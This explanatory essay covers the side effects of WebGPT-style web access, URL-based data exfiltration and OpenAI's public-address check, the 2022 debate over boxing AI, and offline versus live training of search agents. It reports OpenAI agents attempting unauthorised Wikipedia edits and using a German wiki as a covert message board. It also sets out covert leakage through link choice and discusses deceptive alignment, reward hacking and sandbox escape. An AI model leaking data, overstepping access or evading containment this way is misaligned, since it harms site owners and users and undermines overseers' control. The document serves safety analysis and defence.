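Reading a website can have side effects even when its builder made no mistake. Every request uses the server's time, and some ordinary-looking links make the server do a lot of work, such as running a saved search over a large database. A program that fetches links in advance multiplies the load from each user, so one commenter on Signal v. Noise asked other developers whether their sites could handle 20 times the traffic overnight. Another had built systems in which opening a record prevented anyone else from editing it. A program that opened every record in such a system would have blocked all other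 users from editing, even if it made no changes itself.

WebGPT put little load on websites by comparison, since many of its actions in each attempt were scrolling or quoting rather than loading new pages. Best-of-64 sampling multiplied the requests behind each answer, but these went to whichever sites looked relevant, so any one server was unlikely to receive many.

Large groups of agents can overload a server just by reading. Watson's *KI-Agenten attackierten heimlich Wikipedia*, a Swiss news report, summarises an investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. The foundation found that OpenAI's agents had sent millions of automated requests to its public interfaces, mostly to download data, and hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, its structured database. It linked this traffic to a partial outage of that service in May 2026, but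 did not show that the agents alone caused it. The agents did more than read, since they also tried to change text without permission, but the load came from their requests for data.

A web server also usually records the time of each request, the URL requested and the network address of the computer that sent it. Sites use these records to count visitors and list popular articles, and an agent that makes many requests can distort the results in the way Gruber complained about. The distortion is trivial for most sites, but the records matter more when the URL contains something the visitor wanted to keep private.

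### An address that carries a message

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example. A user who lives in London asks ChatGPT where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT has the user's location and offers a car site link that ends in "/car_search/London".

When the user clicks, the browser uses the first part of the address, the site's name, to find the right server. It then sends that server a request that begins:

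GET /car_search/London

The server reads the last word, looks up cars in London and returns a page. It may also write the whole line into its log, where the site's owner can see that someone at this network address is interested in cars in London. The request changed nothing except the log, and it was safe as the HTTP standard defines the term. That definition covers the action requested of the server, not the information that the request reveals to the site's owner.

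Here the user wants to send the city to the site. But the same part of the address could hold a name, a line from an email or a medical detail, and the server would receive it the same way. A hostile page might contain text meant to persuade a model to send such a request.

A model that can only read web pages can still disclose information through its search queries. WebGPT wrote its own queries, and each one went to Microsoft, which runs Bing. If a user had included a friend's name and illness in a question, the model could have put both in a query. Restricting the HTTP request method or preventing the model from submitting forms would not have stopped this. WebGPT had little private information to reveal, however, because it had no access to anyone's email or files and most of its questions were already public on Reddit. An assistant that reads a user's inbox and searches the web in the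 same session could reveal far more through its queries.

### Does it help to follow only existing links?

WebGPT could follow only existing links, so Bing was the only site it could send its own text to. It could not have followed the London link unless some page already contained it.

This limit is stronger than the restriction to GET requests, because it removes the model's own words from the request. But it does not remove the model's choice, and a choice carries information. If a page has *n* links, the model's click can tell the site at most

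log₂ *n* bits

A model that can only click links can send a site's owner very little information. One click on a page with 20 links conveys at most 4.3 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the model spent all 100 of its actions on such clicks within one site, it could convey at most 432 bits, or about 54 characters of ordinary text. The model and the owner would also have to agree on what each click meant. If the model can write web addresses itself, one request can carry a whole paragraph, which the owner can read in the site's log without any such agreement.

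Nakano and colleagues described these as links that "already exist on the web", but websites create many links only when a visitor requests the page containing them. An online calendar creates a page for each month with a link to the next, so a visitor can keep clicking to the year 3000 through pages nobody has opened before. A shop can add a visitor's choices of size, colour or price to every link it shows, so the address grows with each click. Such a site can build a long, specific address from the model's choices, even though the model writes nothing. The rule therefore guarantees that a website produced the link, but not that the address existed before the model arrived.

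Search loosens the limit a little further. A model can search for a page's title and click on the result, so it can reach any page Bing has indexed and anything linked from there. A server can also redirect the browser to a different address, so a model can click a link to one site and end up on another.

None of this prevents damage from badly built links. The revert link on Instiki's wiki already existed, and following it exactly as written caused the damage.

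### The rule that came back in 2026

Later assistants could open addresses they had written themselves, which made leaks through addresses a practical problem. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a check that resembles WebGPT's old limit. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, lists the addresses it has seen on the public web. An agent can open an address on its own only if that exact address is on the list. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks for approval.

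The reasoning is that an address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain a secret from it. OpenAI had considered a list of trusted sites instead, but saw that trusted sites often redirect to other sites and that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click past them.

The check is looser than WebGPT's rule in that an agent may write an address from scratch, as long as the crawler has already seen that exact address. It is stricter about links that a page has only just created, which WebGPT could have followed but the new check treats as unverified. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by March 2026 the company was also applying this protection to searches made by Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. This addresses the leak through search queries, which WebGPT's rule did not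 prevent.

OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it requests. The check does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who had reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023 notes that an agent can still leak a little data by choosing among known addresses. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this weakness. The researcher suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would reduce this leakage but not end it. He also warns that a check protects only products whose developers remember to use it.

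Checking links against the crawler's list protects the user but not the website. A public link that reverts a wiki page could be on the list, and the agent would follow it without a warning. The crawler itself might have triggered the revert when it first found the link.

The table compares these limits with the cap on WebGPT's actions.

| Limit | Side effects it removes | Side effects it leaves |
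|---|---|---|
| GET requests only | Most posts, purchases and edits | Links that change something, server load, log entries, data sent in addresses and queries |
| No login | Most actions that need an account | Changes open to anonymous visitors, addresses that grant permission by themselves |
| Existing links only | Text written by the model in requests to websites | Badly built links, redirects, information in the choice of link, text in search queries |
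| At most 100 actions | Endless browsing in one attempt | Load from many attempts at once |
| Public-address check (2026) | Most private data in addresses an agent opens unprompted | Small leaks through the choice of address, public links that change something, server load |

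## Does keeping models off the web make them safer?

A model without live web access cannot revert a wiki page, overload a server or leak a secret through a web address, so keeping models offline prevents the harms described so far. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also worry about much more capable systems that could cause a catastrophe. It is less obvious that keeping models offline would help against those. Three people argued about this publicly in 2022: Jacob Hilton, who had co-led WebGPT; Paul Christiano, who had suggested the project; and Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the debate.

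None of them claimed that GPT-3 was dangerous online, and Habryka said he did not think it was. They disagreed about what WebGPT would lead to: stronger models with the same kind of access, imitation by other companies, and good or bad habits among researchers.

### How strict would a box have to be?

Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* proposed research on language models that rarely state falsehoods they could have avoided. He called WebGPT an early attempt at this and saw the work as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He considered the objection that such research might let AI "out of the box" by encouraging others to build models that act on the outside world. He took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak.

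He argued that more capable models need less access to do harm. A weak model might need a login and a web form to damage a site, while a strong one might need only links. A restriction would therefore have to be severe to improve safety much, and severe restrictions would hinder research to a degree he found hard to justify. His premise about capability has held up well. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to post messages on a German wiki even though they could send only GET requests.

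Habryka replied that if even slight access would let a capable model do great harm, developers have all the more reason to restrict access heavily. He read Hilton as rejecting a precaution because it was inconvenient, though inconvenience does not show that a precaution is unnecessary. He feared that this attitude at a leading company could lead to human extinction.

He was right that Hilton's argument is incomplete as written. It also needs the premise that even a severe restriction would improve safety too little to justify its drawbacks, and Hilton did not estimate the benefit or the drawbacks. Hilton also weakened his claim about the drawbacks by adding that, if the concern proved more serious than he thought, researchers could pursue truthful AI in ways that involve less interaction with the outside world.

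Habryka doubted that giving up training on the live internet would have held the field back much in 2022. Besides OpenAI's work, he knew of no research that trained AI so directly on the internet, except perhaps at Adept, a start-up. How much OpenAI would have lost depends on whether a model can learn the same skills from stored pages.

Habryka also disputed that only severe restrictions help. He thought even a loose one makes it harder for a model to form a good picture of the outside world or learn how to manipulate people. Hilton had been considering whether a box can stop a harmful action. Habryka's point was that a box can also shape what a model learns, so one that a strong model could break might still be useful. But GPT-3 had learned from a huge collection of web text before anyone connected it to a browser, so keeping it offline would not have kept it ignorant of people. Live access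 could add practice at acting and seeing the results.

### "Reinforcement learning on the internet"

Habryka described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", which he considered about the worst direction AI could take in terms of immediate risks. He preferred this description to talk of letting an AI out of its box because his main complaint was about training.

He argued that this kind of training strongly rewards agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a series of actions. Those actions can have permanent side effects on other people's systems, and people cannot properly supervise a model that can do so many different things. He expected this combination to make models more strategic and harder to understand. He also thought it would increase the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal.

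Habryka's description only partly fits WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues built their best version without reinforcement learning, and Christiano pointed out that the others were rewarded according to human judgements rather than long-run consequences on the internet. The description is a much better fit for a more capable successor that can use web forms. Habryka was worried mainly about WebGPT's successors, so the mismatch does not defeat his argument.

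The objection to live access during training does not settle whether a finished model should have it. Another participant in the debate suggested that some developers might plan to train a system offline, hoping to make it trustworthy, and connect it to the internet only when people started using it. Under this plan, a clumsy action during training would harm nobody, and rewards could not strengthen the habit of exploiting real websites. But the model would first use the live web when people were already relying on it, and some alignment theorists expect that methods that work in the laboratory may fail when a system moves into the world.

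Habryka agreed that it makes little sense to do the reverse, training a model with internet access and then cutting off that access in the hope that the model will be safe. If training has already made the model deceptive, it will still be deceptive after it is disconnected.

### Would a weaker model with web access be safer?

Christiano gave a reason to think that even a severe restriction might not be worthwhile. A developer can make a model more useful by making it smarter or by letting it do more. He preferred "dumber models doing more useful things" to smarter models that achieve impressive results with fewer resources. In his view, most of the risk of catastrophe came from models that optimise in ways people do not understand or that are deceptively aligned, and making models smarter brought both dangers closer. Removing web access would make a model slightly safer but much less useful,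 and a developer who compensated by making it smarter would end up worse off.

His comparison can take the form of an inequality, although he did not write it this way. Let R(c) be the risk from a model of capability c that has web access. Suppose an offline model needs extra capability d to be just as useful, and suppose that disconnecting a model leaves a fraction s of its risk. The offline model is safer only if

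s × R(c + d) < R(c)

If the extra capability doubles the risk, going offline has to remove more than half of that risk to make the model safer, but removing a little over 9% is enough if the extra capability raises the risk by only 10%. Christiano believed that s was close to 1, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous with internet access would very likely be able to cause trouble without it. Neither he nor Habryka gave numerical estimates for s or the effect of d.

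Facebook's chatbot made fewer factual errors with a search engine than a similar model did without one, which is some evidence that internet access can substitute for capability. But this evidence concerns everyday usefulness, and it doesn't show how much more dangerous a model would become if its developers made it capable enough to do without the search engine.

Another participant objected that the inequality treats capability as a single quantity. They wrote that intelligence has many dimensions and that boxing is largely a way to control what kind of knowledge an AI has. Developers might prefer "AI savants" that are brilliant at one task but lack much of the other knowledge that would help them gain power. For example, a model that proves theorems doesn't need information about how a company secures its servers. Keeping such a model offline might barely reduce its usefulness, so d would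 be small, and its lack of knowledge might make s small too.

This is a good argument for boxing specialised systems, but boxing would have done little to make WebGPT safer, because a system that answers Reddit users' questions on subjects from crows to swear words needs broad knowledge. Developers who want an ignorant model also have to control its training data, since a model can learn about computer security from stored text as easily as from a live page.

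Christiano's comparison also assumes that developers who allow more access will accept less intelligence. If a company would build the most capable model it can either way, and only then decides whether to connect it, there is no extra d to weigh. The choice is between R(c) and s × R(c), and keeping the model offline is safer whenever s is below 1. Since 2022 companies have increased both capability and access, as the browsing products of 2023 and their successors show. This makes Christiano's advice about which of the two to hold back a weaker defence of what companies did, though it does not refute the advice.

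He gave a partial answer, writing that a situation in which powerful AI systems exist but nobody has yet used them for what they can do doesn't last long and isn't particularly desirable. On that view, withholding internet access would mostly delay its effects, and the important decision is whether to train the more capable model.

Habryka pointed to another benefit of keeping models offline. Many safety plans depend on preventing an AI from having long-term memory or otherwise persisting between runs. Direct internet access makes this nearly impossible, because the model can store information outside the developer's control and retrieve it later. WebGPT had little chance to do this because it could not write to websites, but OpenAI's later agents did something similar when they used the German wiki as a message board.

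Christiano replied that the AI systems in such plans would have much better ways to cause trouble than the internet, since they would have access to a company's internal systems and would help improve its AI. He argued that if developers restricted the systems tightly enough to prevent this, they would have to compensate by making them so much more intelligent that safety would suffer overall. He expected other AI systems to do more than any secure box to make an uprising difficult.

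He agreed that developers should have more than one layer of defence. He compared the problem to working near someone with a knife, and said developers should aim to build an AI that would not stab them when their backs were turned, but should also not hand it a knife while looking away. He thought that banning web browsing was one of the less useful forms of boxing, and that better security and more careful training would achieve more. He said he might change his mind if he saw a good argument for keeping AI off the internet.

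### What can people learn from small failures?

Hilton thought early work on web access would reveal risks while the stakes were low, give institutions practice in assessing them, and set good precedents. He wanted researchers to evaluate the risks conservatively before starting and to monitor the models appropriately.

Christiano thought that if a successor to WebGPT hacked its reward, the example would do a lot to reduce risk while causing almost no direct harm. A forged Wikipedia edit, for instance, would annoy a few editors, but it would give researchers a real case on which to test remedies. It might also persuade people who consider such behavior far-fetched.

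He believed that boxing could delay such warnings. If every model stayed offline, people would see few failures until a model was much more capable, and they would take longer to recognise AI as dangerous. Meanwhile a company might have a powerful system that was safe only while contained, so a single leak could be catastrophic. This was his main reason for thinking that a norm against internet access could do more harm than good.

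Habryka thought the general argument for discovering risky behaviour early was reasonable, and wanted researchers to do such work sooner rather than later. But he thought it required strong safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of research should soon stop, which he did not think WebGPT had conveyed. Christiano answered that the call for strong protections seemed to assume that small failures would lead to catastrophe, and that Habryka had offered no figures. When Christiano considered the numbers himself, he concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, although he did not publish a calculation.

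Nakano and colleagues had partly addressed what Habryka wanted by asking for a stronger safety case as models improved, but they did not say at what level of capability the work should stop.

Researchers learned little about side effects from WebGPT, since it had few ways to cause them. They did find a milder problem, which was that it chose sources for how convincing they looked. Hilton saw signs that optimising for human judgements was starting to fail as a way to make models truthful, and wanted to try more sophisticated kinds of supervision. The project therefore supports the claim that early work uncovers useful problems, but this problem came from the scoring method, and researchers could also have found it with a model that browsed stored pages.

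Small failures are also less useful if large ones look different. In another discussion of OpenAI's approach, one critic argued that alignment is hard because systems look fine at first and go wrong later. Training on human approval might even select for models that hide their problems. Richard Ngo, another participant, expected researchers to see many examples of the problems the critic listed but not know how to fix them.

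These doubts weaken Hilton's and Christiano's case but do little to support Habryka's. If researchers learn too little about later dangers from connected models, they may learn even less from models with no access. A simulated web might help, since researchers could let a model submit forms and watch for forged evidence without involving a real encyclopaedia. However, they would learn less about how the model behaves on sites that its developers did not build.

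### Where should developers draw the line?

Habryka guessed that most of WebGPT's effect would come from encouraging others to do similar research, and he thought Adept was already pursuing something like it. Christiano considered this the best argument that WebGPT had done serious harm, because it was "a cool thing to do with AI" and might attract more people to the field. He could imagine this making publication harmful overall, but did not believe it had.

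One commenter thought Facebook's earlier work on search was some evidence against this worry, since OpenAI had been following the field rather than leading it. Another replied that Facebook's system was much more limited than WebGPT, which could start new searches and click on links. The reply seems right about the risk. But both projects tried to fix the same weakness of language models within a few months of each other, so someone else would probably have built a browsing model soon if OpenAI had not.

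The disagreement about acceleration went well beyond browsing. Habryka guessed that the average OpenAI researcher brought powerful AI closer about ten times as efficiently as researchers at rival AGI companies such as DeepMind, and probably a hundred times as efficiently as those at most other AI research organisations. Christiano thought almost all acceleration came from larger models and from products that attracted money and publicity. WebGPT was not a product, but Habryka expected it might soon become one. OpenAI released browsing in ChatGPT in 2023, which supports Habryka on that point but doesn't show how much the WebGPT project sped up its arrival.

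Hilton acknowledged that making language models more truthful is economically valuable and so could increase investment in AI. He recommended special caution about publishing and releasing such work. He also thought that a version of WebGPT built purely for its capabilities would have relied far less on human feedback, and that the project had therefore contributed something that would not have happened otherwise.

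One blogger dismissed all of this, writing that it should be obvious to an ordinary reader that "rule number one" is not to give your AI access to the internet. OpenAI had broken this rule during training, in a way it knew a model could exploit, and in the blogger's view had not even pretended to take precautions.

A reader replied that giving an AGI internet access during training might well be a fatal mistake, but that the line had to be drawn somewhere. The reader said OpenAI had explained why it thought WebGPT was on the safe side of that line, so it was wrong to claim that the company had not even pretended to be careful. The reader added that the blogger's rule, taken literally, would mean disconnecting your computer from the internet as soon as you started thinking about AI, whatever program you were running.

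The same reader then suggested a stronger argument for the blogger's view, based on the winner's curse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Similarly, the people who go ahead with dangerous research may be those who are worst at judging its danger. If ten groups could run a dangerous project and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a safe one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Specialists may also weigh the downsides for themselves and overlook those for society. The reader's example was coronavirus research in laboratories at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels.

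A fixed rule helps with this problem because the group that wants to proceed doesn't have to judge the danger. OpenAI relied on judgement instead. Christiano took part in informal discussions about WebGPT's risks and told the team the case for danger was very weak. He believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if there had been convincing arguments against it, partly because people like Hilton would have listened. But he had suggested WebGPT himself, so he was not an outside reviewer. He also feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases despite good arguments against them.

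Hilton's proposal was narrower than the blogger's. He thought developers should think carefully before training models "to perform tasks that actually require real-world side effects". He used "side effects" broadly, to include changes that the task itself calls for, such as booking a flight. His proposal therefore depends on which task developers give the model, while the limits on WebGPT concerned how it could carry out its task.

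| Training task | Needs a form? | Requires a change in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question by following links | No | No |
| Look up a train time through a search form | Yes | No |
| Cancel a subscription by following a link | No | Yes |
| Book a flight | Yes | Yes |

If developers train a model to book flights on the live web, the reward has to depend on whether the model changed something, so training directly strengthens actions that affect other people's systems. Training it only to answer questions rewards few such actions. Hilton kept to this distinction when he described the assistant he hoped to see within a few years. It would attempt any reasonable task a person can do through text, provided the task did not require changes in the real world.

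Hilton's line covers training a model but not using it, so a developer could train a model only to answer questions and then give the finished model a web form without crossing the line. He also asked for careful thought before crossing it, rather than a ban. Companies later crossed it when they sold assistants that could act on a user's behalf.

### A period in which boxes work

Hilton most closely considered a version of the precedent argument in which AI systems may become able to cause serious damage before they can escape from a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run without affecting anything outside. Sandboxing would work during that period, but researchers might fail to contain the systems if they had spent the preceding years getting used to connecting every model to the internet. Hilton did not find this argument persuasive but said he would like to hear a more persuasive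 version.

Habryka replied that this period was central to most practical plans for alignment. As he understood them, companies would build AI systems they did not fully trust, keep them contained and use them to help with alignment research. A habit of connecting models to the internet, he argued, would undermine such a plan during that period.

Christiano denied that this was the main plan. He thought all reasonable approaches aimed to avoid building an AI that wanted to harm people in the first place. Another participant could not name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind who thought about it.

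In response, Habryka quoted OpenAI's description of its alignment plans, in which the company wrote that AI systems do not need "unrestricted access to the internet" to do alignment research. The other participant suspected that OpenAI meant to limit access during training so that the resulting system would be trustworthy, but conceded that Habryka's reading was possible. Because the sentence can support either reading, it doesn't show that OpenAI was counting on containment to control a hostile system.

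Another forum user took the more modest position that it was reasonable to keep AI systems off the internet to gain a few months or perhaps years. They wrote that people broadly agreed boxing could not contain AI for long while capabilities kept growing, but did not agree on whether the extra time made it worth doing. This position avoids Hilton's objection about severity, since a box can be useful for a while even if a later model will break it. Its value depends on how much time it gains and what people do with that time.

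Companies might not have kept to a rule against giving models web access. By the time OpenAI announced WebGPT, one forum member had already concluded that the organisations likely to build AGI do not box their systems, or isolate them from the outside world. If so, plans that rely on containment need either a binding rule imposed on companies from outside or a great deal of persuasion well before the dangerous period begins. Habryka's concern about precedent makes the most sense in this case, because a company that refuses an easy precaution is unlikely to accept a more demanding one.

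### A tenth of a percent, or one percent?

Christiano said he would judge WebGPT very differently if it had contributed more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka was confident that it had. He suggested 1% as a more reasonable starting point, even for someone who did not consider the research especially risky. He argued that WebGPT occupied 4% to 5% of OpenAI's research staff, seemed close to commercial use and probably made the company better at reinforcement learning in general.

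Much of the tenfold difference between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates comes from how they defined risk. Christiano meant direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and from releasing AI to the public, who might use it in unexpected ways. Habryka also considered indirect effects. Christiano accepted that if he included these broadly, for example by counting WebGPT's contribution to OpenAI's success or fundraising, his estimate would move back towards WebGPT's share of OpenAI's activity.

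Even Habryka's 1% is low compared with WebGPT's share of the staff. It would imply that each researcher on the project was only a fifth to a quarter as risky as the average OpenAI researcher, and 0.1% would imply at most a fortieth. The 1% figure looks odd given his claim that WebGPT pointed in about the worst direction for AI, but he offered it as a figure that a sceptic should accept, so his own estimate was presumably higher.

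A share of the risk is also hard to interpret without the total. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's activities carried a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. WebGPT's contribution would then be one in 20,000 if its share were 0.1%, and one in 2,000 if it were 1%. Both are small, but neither would be negligible if the catastrophe threatened everyone. Neither man estimated how much of WebGPT's risk OpenAI would have avoided by training the same model on stored pages.

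### What each side has to assume

Most of the disagreement concerns facts, although some of them are very hard to establish in advance.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Is it empirical? |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models need less access to do harm | Hilton | Yes. Researchers can test models of different strengths with the same limited access |
| Severe restrictions cost research too much | Hilton | Partly. Researchers can measure the cost, but "too much" is a value judgement |
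| With web access, developers will settle for weaker models | Christiano | Yes. It depends on what companies do |
| Intelligence adds far more risk than web access | Christiano | Yes, but nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly |
| Early failures teach people how to prevent later ones | Hilton, Christiano | Yes, but the answer may come too late |
| Training on the live web makes models more strategic and deceptive | Habryka | Yes. Researchers can compare models trained online and offline |
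| Publishing WebGPT led others to follow | Habryka | Yes, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise |
| Companies will need to contain AI systems they do not trust | Habryka | Yes. It depends on their plans and on how well alignment works |
| A leading AI company should accept costly precautions | Habryka | No. It is a judgement about responsibility |

The premise about early failures also depends on how quickly AI capabilities grow. Hilton thought his research programme made most sense if AI able to transform society was 10 to 40 years away and capabilities grew gradually. Researchers would then have time to notice one model forging a source and correct the training of the next. If capabilities rose abruptly, researchers would have little time to learn from small failures, and a box could contain a dangerous model only for a short time.

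## Can a model learn to browse without the live web?

Hilton argued against strict boxes on the assumption that they would greatly hinder research, but nobody in the 2022 debate estimated how much worse WebGPT would have been if it had learned from stored pages. Researchers had been building substitutes for the live web since at least 2017. Since 2025, several teams have compared search models trained with and without the live web, so the difference can now be roughly estimated.

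### Replaying recorded websites

In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues recorded real websites by storing HTTP requests and responses. Crowdworkers wrote questions and showed how to answer them on the real sites with a keyboard and mouse. The team then used imitation and reinforcement learning to train models that completed a range of web tasks.

When a model clicks a link or submits a form on a recorded site, the software looks for a matching request in the recording and returns the stored response. Nothing reaches the real site, so even a POST request cannot place an order or leave a comment.

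However, a recording has no response to a request that nobody made during recording. Suppose it covers 95% of the requests a model might make. A session of 20 requests then has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of avoiding a gap. With 99% coverage, the chance is 82%. A model that explores, as reinforcement learning requires, will run into gaps more often than one that copies the demonstrators.

Requests can also fail to match for trivial reasons, because browsers add timestamps and session codes that change with every visit. *Weblica* (2026) handles this by recording the traffic while a model browses a site, then replaying the session to find which requests no longer match and which parts of them changed. The system uses these changes to write rules about what to ignore on that site. If there is still no exact match, it tries looser ones, and it returns made-up responses to requests that don't matter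 to the task, such as those that collect visitor statistics. The researchers check the rules by replaying the session with the network cut off.

A recording also stays the same whatever the model does. If a model added a false sentence to a recorded Wikipedia article and went back to quote it, the software would return the original page. The model would get no reward for the forgery, so training would not reinforce forging. But recordings are also poorly suited to teaching tasks such as filling a shopping basket, because the basket would not update unless someone happened to record the same choices.

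### Working copies and restricted sites

*WebShop* (2022) introduced a simulated online shop. *ReAct* (2022), a paper on getting language models to alternate between written reasoning and actions, includes an example session in which the model has to buy a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin for less than $50. A search returns 50 results, the first of which costs $10.99, and the session ends with a click on "Buy Now". Because the purchase is simulated, a developer can reward a model for buying the right product without any real payment or delivery.

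WebArena, from 2023, hosts working copies of several kinds of website, with 812 tasks on five simulated sites, according to *DynaWeb* (2026). A working copy runs its own software, so the model's changes are still there when it returns. The Wikipedia forgery could succeed on a copy of an editable encyclopaedia, and training could reinforce it. But the developers control the copy, so they can inspect every edit and restore the site after each attempt. Working copies are therefore well suited to the tripwire tests that Nakano and colleagues suggested.

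Working copies of websites offer less variety than the live web. Five sites cannot prepare a model for every odd layout, and a copy doesn't change when the original does. *BrowserAgent* (2025) used an offline Wikipedia with content up to 2022. A model couldn't learn about later events from it, but practice required little hardware, since one machine ran 64 browsers at once. *DynaWeb* trained a language model to predict which page would appear after an action, so that another model could practise on the predictions. Such a simulator can imitate many sites, but it may invent pages that no real site would return.

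Researchers can also use a real site and remove the dangerous actions. The ethics statement in *ReAct*, published in October 2022, says that its models could neither buy products nor edit Wikipedia. The model could press the "Buy Now" button in WebShop without buying anything, and it had no command for editing Wikipedia. The Wikipedia setup had limits like WebGPT's but allowed access to only one site, and reading pages could still have small side effects. *ReAct* discusses its limits as a matter of ethics, whereas WebGPT's most likely followed from the task it was built for.

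### Training on stored or invented search results

Search is the skill closest to WebGPT's, and researchers have the best comparisons for it. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model reasons in writing, sends a query, receives three passages, and repeats this until it answers. It earns a reward only if its answer exactly matches the reference answer.

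Nobody showed the model when to search, but it learned to search more often as training went on. Across seven sets of factual questions, the version with 7 billion weights averaged 43.1%. A similar model that received passages without this training averaged 30.4%, and one that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without a search engine averaged 27.6%. So stored pages were enough to teach the model to search. But the team also tested the models on the 2018 copy, so these scores don't show whether the skill carries over to the live web.

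In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the search engine with a second language model that reads a query and makes up five short documents. They taught it to imitate search results using real ones, which a language model had collected by querying a search engine. They sorted these results by whether they contained enough information to answer the question, so that the second model could learn to write either useful or unhelpful documents on request. It also saw the question and the correct answer, which helped it write useful documents on subjects it knew little about.

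The team made the task harder over time by raising the probability *p* of unhelpful documents:

p = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^t − 1)/3

Here *t* is the fraction of training completed. For the models with 7 billion weights, *p* rose from 0 to 25% in the first half of training and to 75% by the end, so most of the increase came after the models had learned the basics.

Sun and colleagues then tested their simulator-trained models against models trained on a real search engine with the Search-R1 method, giving all of them live Google results. The simulator-trained models averaged higher in all six pairings, by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. One model with 3 billion weights averaged 34.5% after training with the simulator and 32.8% after training with Google. When the team instead kept the share of unhelpful documents at half throughout training, the simulator-trained model scored 32.6%,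 about the same as the Google-trained one. The simulator's advantage seems to come from control over difficulty, which a live search engine doesn't offer.

Simulated search was also cheaper. The team estimated that about 64,000 searches would cost $586.70 through a commercial Google service and $70.80 in server time with its largest simulator. A smaller simulator cost $17.70, but the model trained with it scored only 30.5%.

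Training offline does not fix a faulty reward. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that rewarding exact matches led the model to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. They switched to a score that also penalises extra words. The long answers were harmless, but a model can carry bad behaviour as easily as good behaviour from a simulation to the live web.

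### Does live training produce a better searcher?

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepResearcher* that training on the live web is "a fundamental requirement" for robust research skills. In their view, training on a fixed collection assumes that the answer is always somewhere in it, while on the web information may be missing, out of date or buried in noise.

Training on the live web required a lot of infrastructure. Each training step involved 256 questions with 16 attempts at each, and each attempt could use up to ten searches or page visits, for a maximum of almost 41,000 per step. The team spread the work over 50 servers and retried requests when websites blocked its crawler or returned irrelevant content. To save money, it also reused results from identical searches made within a set period, such as seven days, so even this training relied partly on stored results.

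DeepResearcher scored highest on all seven question sets when another language model judged the answers. Its lead over the best rival trained with reinforcement learning ranged from 0.8 to 7.2 points. The largest gap was on Bamboogle, whose questions don't all come from Wikipedia. DeepResearcher scored 72.8% there, and R1-Searcher, a system trained on stored text, scored 65.6%. Zheng and colleagues note that R1-Searcher could also search the web during this test and conclude that live training explains the gap.

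The comparison does not support such a strong conclusion. The DeepResearcher team reports that R1-Searcher restricted every query to English Wikipedia and summarised the first three results, while DeepResearcher could search the whole web and choose what to read. That difference alone could explain a gap on questions that go beyond Wikipedia. The team also removed time-sensitive questions from training, such as who currently runs Apple, because their search results could be unreliable, but these are the questions for which a stored copy of the web is least adequate.

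*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, on search with both images and text. It trained two models with identical settings for one pass through the data, one on stored Wikipedia and the other on live Google results. The live-trained model averaged 1.88 points higher across five benchmarks, but local training was 13 times as fast. A longer run might have widened or closed the gap, but this is the best direct estimate of what a search model loses by training offline.

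In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to keep more of the web's variety by storing about 32 million pages from over a million domains. They generated questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, fetched related pages from the live internet, and then deleted the article behind each question so that the model had to find the answer elsewhere. During training the model made 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page visits, for which commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000. The local system had no fee per request, though it still needed servers. It also kept the page visits off other people's websites.

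In tests on the live web, this model scored 71.3% on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. AgentCPM-Explore, a model of the same size trained online, scored 63.9%. The two teams used different data and methods, so the gap cannot be attributed to where the models trained. *SearchGym* (2026) also reports that skills learned in a simulation carried over to the real web. It lists a training cost of $0 for its own model and more than $500 for a web-trained rival.

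*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares the scores and behavior of models trained with simulated and live search engines. The simulator-trained model scored 50.3% on WideSearch, a search benchmark, and the live-trained model scored 45.6%. Both learned to search less, going from about 5 searches per attempt to 3.5. But the simulator-trained model went from opening 2.5 full pages per attempt to opening 4, while the live-trained model dropped to 1.5. The researchers had deliberately left details out of the simulated search summaries, so the simulator-trained model had to open pages to find them. Real summaries often contained enough information, so the live-trained model learned to open fewer pages.

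A developer can use this to encourage careful reading, but the model also learns the simulator's quirks, whether or not the developer intended them.

| Comparison | Offline score | Live score | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 7-billion-weight base model | 40.9% | 39.5% | The simulator controlled difficulty |
| Zheng and colleagues, Bamboogle | 65.6% | 72.8% | Method, training data, and how much of the web each could search |
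| *ProMMSearchAgent*, five benchmarks | 1.88 points lower | 1.88 points higher | None in the settings, but only one pass through the data |
| Qu and colleagues, GAIA | 71.3% | 63.9% | Method and training data |
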